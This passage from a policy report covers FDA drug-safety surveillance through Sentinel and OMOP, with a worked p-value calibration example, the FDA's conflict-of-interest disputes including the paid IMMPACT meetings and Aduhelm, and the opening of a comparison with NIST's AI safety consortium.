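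Nine positive controls were too few to compare the methods closely. In a larger experiment, OMOP used 165 positive and 234 negative controls in five databases. The controls covered heart attacks, liver injury, kidney failure and bleeding in the upper gut. Self-controlled methods generally did best. They compare periods when a patient was taking a drug with periods when the same patient was not, so lasting differences between patients cannot distort the result.

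The later review *Methods for drug safety signal detection* found some evidence in favour of self-controlled designs, machine learning and a form of statistical matching that uses many patient characteristics, but no method did best for every drug and outcome. Researchers had hardly tested any of the methods on harms that develop slowly, which is an important gap because the risk from Vioxx became clear in APPROVe only after 18 months.

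The choice of database also matters. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series for Drug Safety Signal Detection* tested one self-controlled method on 162 pairs in four databases, and the results matched across all four for only about a third of the pairs. Counting an alarm in any one database as a signal caught 88 percent of the real harms but cleared only 41 percent of the harmless pairs. Requiring an alarm in all four cleared 90 percent of the harmless pairs but caught only 13 percent of the harms. A regulator with access to many databases therefore has to decide how many must show an alarm before it acts.

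### Calibration with negative controls

Negative controls, which are drugs known not to cause an outcome, can also show how far to trust a particular study. The estimated relative risks for many such drugs should cluster around 1, meaning no effect. If they cluster around 1.2 instead, the data or the method is biased. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* describes a technique that Martijn Schuemie, who worked on OMOP's methods, proposed with several colleagues. They used the spread of these estimates to recalculate a study's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the drug had no effect.

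Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study finds 1.5 times as many heart attacks among users of a drug, with a standard error of 0.15. Statisticians do this calculation with the logarithms of the ratios. Suppose also that the same method, applied to a set of harmless drugs, gives ratios that average 1.2 and vary with a standard deviation of 0.20. The calibrated test measures how far the drug's result lies from 1.2 instead of from 1, and allows for both kinds of uncertainty:

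(ln 1.5 − ln 1.2) ÷ √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.223 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 0.89

| | Ordinary test | Calibrated test |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio expected from a harmless drug | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Combined uncertainty | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Distance from the expected ratio, in units of uncertainty | 2.70 | 0.89 |
| p-value | 0.007 | 0.37 |

The ordinary p-value is well below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researchers would report a significant risk. The calibrated p-value shows that this method often produces such a result for harmless drugs.

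In 2014, Schuemie and colleagues applied three common study designs to negative controls and found that ordinary tests produced significant results for harmless drugs far more often than the expected 5 percent of the time. They estimated that at least 54 percent of published findings with p-values below 0.05 would lose their significance after calibration. This figure is an extrapolation from the biases they measured in a few designs to many other studies. It means that the studies were weaker evidence than they appeared, not that more than half of the suspected drugs were safe.

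Calibration can also hide real harm. In the invented case, a ratio would have to be at least about 1.96 to remain significant after calibration. The ratio in APPROVe was about 1.9, so it would have fallen narrowly short if it had come from such a biased observational study rather than a randomised trial.

Calibration depends on choosing negative controls that share the biases of the drug under study. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a study of whether certain antibiotics damage the aorta, used 38 negative controls, including vitamin C, an acne cream and the diarrhoea drug loperamide. But patients prescribed an acne cream may differ from those who need an antibiotic for a serious infection. *Negative controls and how to use them* warns that researchers cannot verify the assumption of shared bias, and that opposite biases can cancel out and make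 a flawed study look sound.

### How Sentinel keeps the data with their holders

In 2007, Congress passed FDAAA, which required the FDA to build a system with access to data on at least 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. *Update on FDA's Sentinel Initiative* (Racoosin, 2011) lists these targets and the two pilots the agency had started in October 2009. One linked federal agencies. The larger one, Mini-Sentinel, was a four-year, $72 million contract with the insurer Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, according to Pink Sheet's *"Mini Sentinel" With Harvard Gets FDA Halfway To Health Record Target*.

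The FDA met the first target on time. *Design considerations, architecture, and use of the Mini-Sentinel distributed data system* reports that Mini-Sentinel had data on 99.3 million health plan members by July 2011. A year later it had data on 160 million people, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA launched the full Sentinel System in February 2016.

The data stay with the insurers and health systems that collected them, known as Sentinel's data partners. Each partner converts its records to Sentinel's own common data model and keeps them behind its firewall. To answer a question, the Sentinel Operations Center, led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, writes one program for all the partners to run on their records. They return summary results, such as how many new users of a drug had a heart attack. The centre combines these and reports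 to the FDA, which never holds the patients' records.

This design protects privacy and makes cooperation easier for the insurers. Aetna, Humana and Elevance compete for customers, but all three can contribute to a Sentinel study without showing one another their members' records. The FDA gave another reason for the design in an early progress report: every database has its own peculiarities, and its owner can help interpret the results.

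By April 2024, Sentinel's main database held 1.3 billion person-years of data under 371 million patient identifiers, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The number of identifiers exceeds the population of the United States, so some people must appear more than once, probably because they changed insurers. Sentinel was receiving new data on 128.7 million enrolled people. Each identifier covers only about three and a half years on average, which makes slow-developing harms such as cancer hard to study.

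### From an infant's low blood sugar to a new warning

One Sentinel study began with a published case of an infant who developed severely low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a benign growth of blood vessels. Beta-blockers are mainly heart and blood-pressure drugs, but doctors also prescribe some to children for uses the FDA has not approved. When FDA staff found the report, they did not know how many children took the drugs or how often those children developed severely low blood sugar.

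The FDA opened a formal safety evaluation in 2021 and used Sentinel to count the children who received each beta-blocker, tally the conditions for which doctors prescribed it and estimate how often the children developed low blood sugar. The agency considered these results together with its own adverse event reports, other published cases and calls to poison centres.

The FDA then approved a new warning for the whole class of drugs. The labels now describe the risk to children and to people who cannot communicate their symptoms. A doctor discovered the problem and published the case, but Sentinel's data helped the FDA to judge a risk that individual reports could not measure.

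The FDA has also used Sentinel to relax restrictions. Patients taking clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, had to have regular blood tests because it can destroy white blood cells. Sentinel analysts examined how closely patients and doctors followed the testing requirement and how often the blood disorder occurred. After hearing this and other evidence in November 2024, advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation rules were unnecessary, and the FDA ended the programme that imposed them in June 2025.

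Other questions take much longer. In 2019 an interim report from a pregnancy registry suggested that two drugs for excessive sleepiness, modafinil and armodafinil, might cause heart defects in babies. Sentinel analyses in 2019 and 2020 found no association. The FDA asked for another analysis in 2022 to look for other birth defects. That analysis also found no association, but the agency was still reviewing the result in September 2025.

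Since 2022 the FDA has also used Sentinel to look for unsuspected harms. TreeScan software searches thousands of diagnoses for any that occur unusually often after patients start a drug. It has mostly found side effects already known from clinical trials, such as nausea with semaglutide. By the end of 2024, two alerts had led to formal safety evaluations, both of which the FDA closed at a preliminary stage. These results are reassuring about the drugs but do not yet show that the search can find an unknown danger.

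### How often Sentinel can answer the question

The core of Sentinel is its Active Risk Identification and Analysis system (ARIA), which combines the partners' data with standard analysis programs. Under the 2007 law, the FDA can require a company to do a study only if the agency finds that adverse event reports and ARIA would not be sufficient. If ARIA is sufficient, the FDA plans to do the study itself.

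Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA judged ARIA insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, or 60 percent, according to a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024). Maro, Nguyen and colleagues report that the agency used ARIA to evaluate the other 133 and had closed 54 of those evaluations by the end of 2021. From 2016 to 2024, the share judged insufficient was about 58 percent.

ARIA has replaced few company studies at the time of a drug's approval. By the end of 2024, the FDA had judged it sufficient for 26 serious risks of 11 drugs where the agency might otherwise have required a study. The FDA had completed work on 16 of these risks, but they involved only four products. Half of the 16 concerned one alcohol injection for a heart condition.

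The Sentinel Operations Center counted the reasons for insufficiency between 2022 and 2024, leaving out concerns about pregnancy. Some concerns had more than one.

| Reason ARIA was insufficient | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Too few laboratory results or other structured clinical data | 60 |
| Diagnosis codes could not identify the condition well enough | 43 |
| No validated way to find the condition from codes | 25 |
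| Information was only in doctors' notes or other free text | 25 |
| Patients were not followed for long enough | 25 |
| Data came from another source that Sentinel could not link | 21 |
| No record of medicines bought without a prescription | 9 |

The last of these would have mattered for Vioxx, since many people buy aspirin themselves and it affects their risk of a heart attack.

Some of the findings reflect the FDA's standards. Eight concerns involved a rare brain infection that can affect patients on certain drugs for multiple sclerosis. Researchers already had a method for identifying the infection from claims, and about 90 percent of the cases the method found were real. The FDA wanted either a review of medical charts or a method developed specifically for patients with multiple sclerosis. That demand is reasonable when a few false cases could change the result, but it shows that sufficiency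 is partly a matter of judgement.

At a meeting in December 2025, the FDA told drug companies how Sentinel had been used since 2016. The minutes, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), list 784 completed analyses, which contributed to 12 label changes, eight reviews of new products, four public safety warnings and one product withdrawal, among other uses. There were far fewer label changes than analyses, partly because one study can include many analyses and partly because many studies found no need to act, including 17 between 2022 and 2024.

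It is harder to tell whether the 2007 reforms have made the FDA act faster. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026) compared drugs approved before and after the law and found no overall difference in the time from approval to the first safety action. But among drugs that had such an action within five years, the action came sooner for those approved after the reforms. The study examined the law's new powers as a whole, so neither result directly tests Sentinel.

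### Disputes over access and money

Drug companies help pay for Sentinel through user fees, and in late 2025 their trade associations began negotiating its funding for the period after September 2027. They said they would have expected the FDA to find ARIA sufficient more often as the system matured. The companies have a financial interest in this, because each such finding can spare one of them a study. But the complaint is fair, since Congress told the FDA to use the system before requiring a study.

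FDA officials replied that most of the problems came from the limits of claims data and gaps in methods. According to the FDA's minutes of 10 December, they said a newer network that links claims to electronic health records had shown that many of these problems could be solved. That network covers about 25 million people, far fewer than the main database, so it will have too few users of some drugs. The Sentinel Operations Center was also less optimistic about diagnosis codes, writing in its own assessment that in many cases no improvement to the programme would overcome their limits.

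The companies also wanted more access to the data, a clearer explanation of the sufficiency findings, and quarterly meetings. They asked for Sentinel's total annual spending since 2018, split between user fees and money from Congress, because they believed the fees were meant to supplement public money, not replace it. The FDA said these were historical costs and that its forthcoming request for bids would be a better guide to future costs. It had already told the companies how Sentinel's staff positions were divided among the agency's centres. It agreed to consider adding job titles but declined to provide information about individual projects. In later talks it called parts of the companies' proposal "not feasible".

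The FDA publishes the results of all Sentinel's ARIA analyses, and the code for those that test whether a drug is linked to a harm, so outsiders can repeat those analyses on their own data. It is less open about suspected harms that it hasn't resolved. In the 2025 assessment, for example, it blacked out the harm it was investigating in combined hormonal contraceptives. Early disclosure could frighten women into stopping a safe contraceptive, but secrecy prevents outside scientists from checking the concern.

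In 2019 the FDA awarded the Harvard Pilgrim institute a five-year contract worth up to $220 million, according to Harvard Medical School. On 26 March 2026 it awarded Harvard Pilgrim another $31.7 million, according to the notice for the *Sentinel System Bridge Contract*. The FDA's *Intent to Sole Source for Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026) said this would keep Sentinel running until the agency could award a new contract competitively. For the years after 2027, the FDA asked the companies only to maintain the existing operating funds. It also proposed to spend some of that money on ten FDA employees to do analyses that contractors do now.

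The next version, Sentinel 3.0, would abandon the distributed design. The FDA told companies in November 2025 that it planned to put all the data on one central platform, where its own staff could analyse them directly. This could make studies faster and reduce the agency's dependence on contractors. But insurers would have to release data they now keep behind their own firewalls. The FDA would also lose some of the data owners' help with interpretation, which it once gave as a reason for leaving the data with them. In 2026 the agency was still doing market research for the new system.

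### Outside users and OMOP's successor

The FDA cannot give drug companies access to Sentinel on its own, because the data partners decide who uses their records. Companies can apply through Innovation in Medical Evidence Development and Surveillance (IMEDS), a programme of the Reagan-Udall Foundation. IMEDS lets a company query part of the Sentinel network in much the same way as the FDA does, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. The company doesn't see the patients' records.

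OMOP's research laboratory also moved to IMEDS when the partnership ended in 2013. Many of its scientists continued their work in a new international collaboration, Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), which now maintains OMOP's common data model. Researchers can convert their own databases to the model and run the same study in several places without asking a regulator. *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data*, for example, used the model to study an eye disease in five American databases.

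OHDSI and Sentinel have remained in contact. OHDSI collaborates in Sentinel's centre for new methods, and Racoosin (2025), formerly Sentinel's scientific lead at the FDA, spoke at OHDSI's annual symposium about the 2007 safety powers. The FDA is paying for two Sentinel projects on negative controls, due by September 2027, after companies asked for better methods they could use to study both safety and effectiveness.

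The origins of OMOP and Sentinel still affect who controls the work. OMOP brought rival companies together with the FDA to determine how well different statistical methods performed. The answer was useful to all of them, and no company stood to lose a product because one method performed worse than another. The FDA commissioned Sentinel as a service to meet a legal duty. According to the Sentinel Initiative, the agency sets the program's priorities, requests the studies and reviews all the work.

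Drug companies could hardly have had the same role in Sentinel, because its studies can lead to warnings on their own products. Merck would have had an obvious interest in how analysts chose the comparison group for a study of Vioxx. In January 2026 the FDA and the companies discussed a more limited role, in which companies could voluntarily send the agency "concept briefs" for studying serious safety problems in drugs already on the market.

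## Legal and ethical limits on a regulator inside an industry consortium

Because drug companies have a stake in the results, they do not run Sentinel's studies. In a research consortium, the FDA itself has conflicting roles, since it advises on tests that it will later judge. Federal law limits what its scientists may do in the meantime. The most damaging dispute about such work concerned private meetings on painkiller trials, which companies paid an outside organiser to attend alongside FDA officials.

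### What the law forbids at a consortium meeting

Suppose eight companies planning a study of a new kidney marker invite an FDA toxicologist to their meeting. Before she accepts, she has to check her finances. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars federal employees from taking a substantial part in a particular matter that affects their financial interests, and giving advice counts as taking part. The statute also covers the interests of her spouse, her minor children, and any organisation she serves as a director or is negotiating with for a job. If one of the eight companies had begun discussing a job with her, she would have to stay away. A violation can bring a year in prison, or five years if it was wilful.

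The same statute makes it difficult for officials to sit on a consortium's board. A director owes loyalty to the organisation, so if the toxicologist joined the board, the consortium's financial interests would count as hers and she could not advise the FDA on a grant to it. In 1996 the Justice Department concluded that the statute generally barred officials from sitting on outside boards as part of their government work. The Office of Government Ethics created an exemption for nonprofit boards in 2013. Congress can also authorise board service itself, as it did when it put the FDA commissioner on the Reagan-Udall Foundation's board.

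The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency sets up or uses a group to obtain collective advice. The group then needs a charter and a balanced membership, and must normally announce its meetings and hold them in public. An FDA toxicologist in a consortium may ask each company's scientist for an opinion or exchange facts with the whole group. She may not ask the members to agree on what the agency's standard should be, because that would turn the consortium into a private FDA panel.

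Courts have read the Federal Advisory Committee Act narrowly, so it seldom covers a group that the government did not set up and does not control. A consortium can therefore usually send the FDA a recommendation on its own initiative. But if a panel violates the Act, a court can bar the government from using its advice, as a federal appeals court did in 1994 with a scientific report on the Alabama sturgeon, a rare fish.

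The toxicologist may also know, from a ninth company's confidential file, that the marker missed kidney damage in that company's animals. Trade-secret law forbids her to tell the meeting, and even a pointed question about that type of compound could reveal the secret. She can recommend testing a wider range of compounds if she would give the same advice without having read the file. The FDA may share confidential data with a contractor that needs them for the agency's work and agrees to protect them, but a consortium member has no right to receive them.

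The toxicologist also cannot make policy at the meeting. Under the FDA's rules, an employee's oral advice is her own best judgement and does not bind the agency. Before the FDA puts a significant new policy into guidance, it normally has to publish a draft and invite comments. It may take early input from outside groups, for example through public meetings and workshops. She can therefore tell the companies that six test compounds look too few, but she cannot announce that the FDA will expect every developer to use the marker.

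With some exceptions, an FDA employee may accept no more than $20 worth of food or gifts from a company on one occasion, and no more than $50 worth from that company in a year. She may not take a fee for speaking about her official work. Before taking company money for a project, a formal critical path partner of the FDA must give the funding assurance that FDAAA requires. None of these rules clearly covers a fee that a company pays to someone else to attend a meeting with FDA employees.

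Making the toxicologist an adviser without a vote, as C-Path did with regulators, removes several of these problems. She owes no loyalty to the consortium, its members reach their own conclusions, and nobody can mistake her opinion for an FDA commitment. The problems with trade secrets and gifts remain, as does any financial conflict, since advice alone can break the conflict-of-interest statute. She also keeps her influence, because companies are unlikely to ignore a scientist whose agency will judge their work.

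### Paying to attend the IMMPACT meetings

Robert Dworkin and Dennis Turk, medical professors at the universities of Rochester and Washington, began holding meetings in 2002 on how to test painkillers. They called the project the Initiative on Methods, Measurement, and Pain Assessment in Clinical Trials (IMMPACT). Each meeting brought together 30 to 40 people from universities, the FDA, NIH and drug companies. Up to 14 of them represented companies, and only the companies paid.

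The fees became public in October 2013, after an Ohio lawyer, Craig Mayton, obtained hundreds of emails through a public records request to the University of Washington. The fullest account is a Washington Post article by Peter Whoriskey, which the blog PharmaGossip reposted as *What price influence?* (2013). Companies paid $20,000 for a meeting in 2003 and $25,000 later. The Washington Informer, carrying a parallel investigation by the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel and MedPage Today, put the highest fee at $35,000 and reported that the private meetings took place in expensive hotels at least once a year.

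When an Eli Lilly representative objected to the price in 2003, Dworkin wrote to Turk that companies were "getting a huge amount for very little money". He listed "impact on FDA thinking" as the first benefit, and also mentioned learning what the FDA thought, meeting leading academics and becoming an author of journal articles.

Another company's representative learned that ten companies had signed up at $25,000 each and asked whether it really cost $250,000 to hold a meeting in Washington. Dworkin later told the Post that a meeting could cost up to $150,000, and that the organisers had trouble setting a price because they never knew how many sponsors they would find. On those figures, ten companies would have left a surplus of $100,000. Dworkin and Turk each received up to $50,000 for a meeting. They said the money went into their university research accounts and paid for assistants, expenses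 and a small part of faculty time.

FDA officials attended IMMPACT's meetings, sat on its steering committee and wrote papers with company employees, according to the Star Tribune's *Big drug firms paid for access to FDA painkiller meetings, e-mails say* (2013), a shorter version of the Post's article. In a 2007 presentation called "The Impact of IMMPACT", Bob Rappaport, who led the FDA's painkiller division, acknowledged the group's influence on the agency's thinking. The FDA said its officials gained nothing financially from the meetings, but two of them later became consultants to the drug industry.

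An NIH employee warned the organisers that critics could call the meetings a "pay to play process", and suggested holding them on the NIH campus and opening them to anyone interested. Dworkin replied that it was "difficult to imagine how an open meeting would develop consensus recommendations". But the FDA's advisory committees regularly debate and vote on recommendations in public.

### The trial design behind the controversy

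Painkillers are hard to test because many patients improve on a placebo and because a drug that helps one person may do nothing for another. Companies believed ordinary trials were missing the benefits of some effective drugs. One of IMMPACT's aims was to design trials that would avoid these false negatives.

Michael Carome of Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, objected to a trial design called "enriched enrollment." He believed that an FDA policy on it had grown out of the meetings, according to 1boringoldman, a blog that quoted the Journal Sentinel's article. In this design, everyone first takes the drug. The company then removes patients who do not respond or cannot tolerate it, and randomly assigns the rest to continue or switch to a placebo.

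Suppose 1,000 patients start a drug, and 600 of them get relief and tolerate it. The company keeps some of these 600 on the drug and switches the rest to placebo. At the end, 70 percent of those kept on the drug have relief, compared with 40 percent of those on placebo, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the other 400 patients would have gained nothing from the drug, the difference across all 1,000 would be 18 points.

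The trial also makes the drug look safer, because patients with bad side effects have already dropped out. With opioids, patients who switch to a placebo may also suffer withdrawal, which can increase their pain and reveal which group they are in. C-Path's Parkinson's scan also enriches a trial, but it does not cause these problems because doctors use it to choose patients before anyone takes the drug.

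The design is still useful because doctors normally stop prescribing a painkiller to patients it does not help, and they want to know how well it works in those who would stay on it. The FDA might well have reached the same policy without the meetings. Researchers had described the basic method in 1975, long before IMMPACT, and the agency's draft guidance of December 2012 covered enrichment in many diseases besides pain.

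### The reaction in Congress and the FDA's defence

On 9 October 2013, Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a state with severe opioid addiction, wrote to FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg to call for a full investigation. He claimed that companies had used a $25,000 contribution to influence the FDA's delay in tightening controls on the opioid hydrocodone. He also demanded details of every meeting at which anyone had paid more than $1,000 to the FDA or an organiser. *In 'Pay-for-Access' Story, Could FDA Be Experiencing its First Scandal of 2013?* (Gaffney, 2013) pointed out that this would include nearly every major conference FDA staff attended. One medical device conference that year charged up to $2,595.

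Later that month the FDA announced that it would recommend the tighter controls. The next day it approved Zohydro, a pure hydrocodone drug that its outside advisers had voted 11 to 2 against approving. Zohydro's main trial had used enriched enrolment. ACEP Now, a publication for emergency doctors, reported that the drug's original manufacturer may have taken part in the meetings.

On 26 February 2014, Manchin and Senator David Vitter asked the University of Rochester for the companies' names, their payments and the attendance lists. The senators said the meetings might have influenced both the Zohydro approval and the delay over hydrocodone (Gaffney, 2014, *FDA 'Pay-to-Play' Scandal Drags on as Senators Press Agency, Academics for Details*). Manchin also complained that the FDA had not fully answered his first letter.

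Hamburg defended the approval on medical grounds in *Senate Hearing 113-786*. She said that hydrocodone had previously been available only in combination with acetaminophen, which can cause fatal liver damage at high doses. Some patients needed hydrocodone without acetaminophen. She also said that the outside advisers had voted before the FDA tightened the labels for this class of drugs.

The FDA defended the meetings partly on legal grounds. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in its drug centre, said strict rules on openness and funding applied to the agency's own public-private partnerships, but IMMPACT "was set up as a private group". In a statement to CBS News' *Reports*, the agency said it knew of no improprieties and that its staff had recently discussed only trial design, never a particular painkiller. Dworkin said the group had wanted to help everyone develop better trials, and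 that he knew of no published criticism of its guidelines. The organisers had also posted the presentations online.

The emails are good evidence that companies expected to influence the FDA, and Rappaport's presentation suggests that IMMPACT did influence it. Neither shows that a company obtained approval for a drug by paying for a seat. But the FDA's defence does not answer the main objection. A discussion of trial design can be worth more to a company than a discussion of its drug, because the design may affect every painkiller it tests. A patient group that wanted stricter trials would have had no comparable opportunity.

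### What changed after the emails

By 2013 IMMPACT was less private than Throckmorton's answer implied. In September 2010 the FDA gave the University of Rochester a $1 million contract to set up a partnership on painkiller trials, now called ACTTION, with Dworkin in charge. IMMPACT became part of ACTTION in 2011, two years before the emails appeared. A slide presentation published by ACTTION lists the use of existing activities and expertise as one reason for choosing Rochester. ACTTION describes its work as closely aligned with the Critical Path Initiative.

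From the start, the FDA expected ACTTION to need company money. The first contract lasted only a year, and by May 2011 officials were looking for private donors, according to BioCentury's *Shaking the cup for pain* (2011).

When the emails appeared, the FDA said it was looking into the matter, and the trade press expected new rules for its dealings with industry (Citeline, *FDA/Industry Interactions Might Get Revised Rules Of Road After Opioid Publicity*). The agency stayed in the partnership. Less than a year later it increased ACTTION's funding and added a three-year contract to analyse patient-level data that companies had submitted to the FDA from painkiller trials (ACTTION, *ACTION Awarded 3-year Contract and Increased Cooperative Agreement Funding from FDA*, 2014). The contract gave Dworkin's team access to data that an ordinary consortium member could not have obtained from an FDA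 adviser.

A later FDA award to Dworkin's team was worth up to $4 million over five years, according to the University of Rochester Medical Center's *FDA Funds Study of Therapies for Pain, Addiction, Sedation*. AI Analytics, drawing on federal records, lists what is probably the same grant, which began with $800,000 in 2022 and runs until August 2027.

Companies also continued to pay, and ACTTION acknowledges industry sponsors for every year from 2011 to 2022. The University of Rochester holds the money, and a management committee reviews the budget every quarter before the university pays anything. These controls are better than having two professors negotiate fees by email, but companies were still helping to finance a partnership that included their regulator.

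The FDA has since discussed enriched enrolment more openly. In April 2023 it held an advisory committee meeting on a proposed long-term opioid study and published a full transcript. Speakers for a consortium of opioid makers explained the study, and an academic spoke separately about enriched designs. Manchin and Senator Edward Markey asked the agency to abandon the plan. *Brandeis Must Confront the Human Cost of Opioid Restrictions*, an article in Pain News Network, objected that the senators had earlier complained of too little research on long-term use. Both sides could learn what the companies were proposing without obtaining private emails.

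### Aducanumab and the danger of working with one company

Unlike a consortium, the FDA's collaboration with Biogen on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm) concerned one company's product and included no competitors. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. After analysing more data, it concluded that one trial had succeeded at a high dose but the other had not. FDA staff then worked closely with Biogen on how to interpret the results.

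*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, then under Democratic control. The committees found at least 115 meetings, calls and emails between the FDA and Biogen in the 12 months from July 2019. NeurologyLive reported that at least 66 interactions were not properly recorded.

The FDA and Biogen also prepared a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, who normally receive a separate document from each. According to Common Dreams, FDA officials wrote at least one paragraph of Biogen's part. A joint document makes it hard for advisers to tell the company's case from the regulator's assessment of it. The advisers opposed approval, but the FDA approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.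 Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year.

The committees called the process "rife with irregularities". They concluded that the FDA might have avoided the criticism by following its own guidance and practices, according to JURIST's *US House committee report challenges FDA approval of Alzheimer’s drug* (2022). Biogen and the FDA maintained that their dealings were appropriate. The agency added that it was already carrying out the committees' recommendations, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022).

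A consortium makes some of this less likely. Rivals would have noticed if the FDA had written part of one member's submission, and C-Path's rule against discussing individual products would have excluded the subject. But a consortium's written safeguards also depend on people following them, and FDA staff did not always keep proper records of their dealings with Biogen, even though the rules already required it.

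### Capture and the evidence for it

Critics call this danger regulatory capture. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* defines it as a result or process in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly acts to turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The article raises the possibility that the drug industry captured the FDA when the agency accepted misleading statements on the label of the opioid OxyContin. Curtis Wright, who supervised the FDA's review of the drug, later worked for its manufacturer, Purdue.

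A regulator in a consortium could be captured even if no company offered its staff jobs. A reviewer who has spent three years advising on a study of a kidney marker may be reluctant to find the study inadequate, since this would reflect badly on her own advice. She also knows the people who did the work, and her agency counts each new tool as a success. She might therefore accept evidence that she would have questioned from strangers.

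*Lessons from Corporate Influence in the Opioid Epidemic* (Marks, 2020) proposes a "norm of separation" between public bodies and companies. Marks argues that partnerships are ordinarily vehicles for corporate influence and that conflict-of-interest policies have not been enough to prevent it. On this view, the FDA should not join a consortium, even as a non-voting member.

Separation would have its own drawback. Qualification already takes years and often fails, and companies that learned the FDA's standards only at the end would waste more work. *From Opioid Pain Management to Opioid Crisis in the USA* also argues that no single group can solve the opioid crisis and that drug companies should contribute their expertise. That is a good reason for the FDA to talk to companies, but it does not justify charging for the conversation or keeping it private.

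Defenders of consortia reply that favouritism is harder when several rivals take part and the methods and decisions are public. A company has good reason to object to a test that suits only a competitor's drug. Publication also lets outsiders check exaggerated claims, such as FNIH's praise for adiponectin.

The FDA's decisions on shared tools offer some evidence against leniency. The agency pays much of C-Path's budget, yet it gave only letters of support to two C-Path markers that European regulators qualified, and it accepted the institute's four questionnaires only for exploratory use. A captured agency would presumably have been more generous. But these cases do not rule out leniency towards other tools. A better test would compare how often qualified tools later proved unreliable, with and without FDA staff involved in their development. Too few tools have been qualified for that comparison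 to mean much yet.

Rivalry is also weak protection when all the companies want the same thing. Every painkiller maker at an IMMPACT meeting could gain from trials that missed fewer benefits, but none had an equal interest in detecting more harm. That concern had to come from the FDA and academic members.

Adding patients to the meeting might help, but not if companies also pay the groups that represent them. In October 2026, RAPS's *Study* described research finding that, at some FDA advisory committee meetings, more than half of the patient and consumer representatives had connections to organisations with active ties to industry.

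### Private contacts and lost staff in 2026

FDA leaders also meet drug executives outside any consortium. The agency's rules call for a public calendar of senior officials' meetings with outsiders, but its entries give little idea of what anyone said. The formal meetings that companies can request while developing a drug leave a much better record. The FDA issued final guidance on these meetings on 13 August 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on formal meetings with drug and biologics sponsors*. They follow a set procedure, but they are confidential because they concern individual products.

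The negotiations over user fees are more open because the FDA publishes the minutes. BioSpace's *FDA Sets Scope for Attempt To Reduce Manufacturing-Related Approval Rejections* used them to show which proposals the agency had accepted or refused for a new type of meeting about drug factories. For example, the FDA refused to let companies use the meetings to discuss inspection schedules. IMMPACT's members could have kept similar minutes without revealing trade secrets.

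FDA staff still worry about outside influence. In July 2026, they raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest ahead of a panel on peptides, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

The agency also has fewer people to send to such meetings. In 2025 the health department laid off thousands of FDA employees, and others retired early. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported on 12 November that the agency was still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions. It also had no confirmed commissioner, because Marty Makary had left in May and Heidi Overton, whom President Trump nominated in August, was still awaiting Senate confirmation.

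Turnover just below the commissioner has been as rapid. The heads of the centres for drugs and for biological products left in the spring, and acting directors replaced them, according to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. A company planning a five-year project with the FDA cannot be sure that the next director will support it.

When the FDA is short of staff, its consortium work is likely to suffer before its drug reviews do. The agency has agreed to deadlines for reviewing applications in return for user fees, but no law requires it to send a toxicologist to a consortium. A division will sensibly keep its reviewers on applications, so the companies will get less of the advice that made cooperation worthwhile.

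Staff losses could also increase the risk of capture, since an agency with less expertise has to rely more on what companies tell it. Mintz reports that many long-serving officials left in the 18 months to June 2026. Experienced reviewers are the most useful advisers to a consortium because they remember which tests failed before, and they are also best able to correct its members.

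## The US AI consortium and the Frontier Model Forum compared with the Critical Path Institute

Drug companies valued the FDA's advice partly because the agency would later review their drugs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, does not approve products, but since 2024 it has run an artificial intelligence (AI) consortium with many more members than C-Path's first one. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models under separate agreements with their developers. Those developers share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they set up and fund. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has collected money from rival developers to pay for outside research.

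### How NIST set up its consortium

On 2 November 2023, NIST invited organisations to join a consortium that would support the new US AI Safety Institute. According to the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST wanted a "convening space" where members could exchange knowledge and do joint research. Members would contribute expertise, data, AI models or the use of their buildings. Their nine tasks included developing benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, criteria for workforce skills, and guidance on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

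NIST received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024 and chose participants on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST (2024) named the first members that February. They included Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, but also Bank of America, several universities and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. More than 280 organisations eventually joined.

C-Path's safety consortium had only 18 members, all drug companies with much the same testing problems. A bank and a trade union may both care about AI safety, but they have no rival tests to compare. The size of NIST's consortium gave it a wide range of advice but probably also made members less willing to disclose anything sensitive.

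The members started work in January 2024 in five groups, on generative AI risks, synthetic content, capability evaluation, red-teaming, and safety and security. When NIST reorganised the consortium 28 months later, it credited the members with laying a foundation for measuring AI but named no test that they had validated together. At about the same age, C-Path's consortium had persuaded American and European regulators to accept seven kidney markers.

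The drug companies had an easier scientific problem. They had already developed their tests and could check them against visible organ damage in rats. There is no equally simple way to find out whether a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon.

### What members promise, share and own

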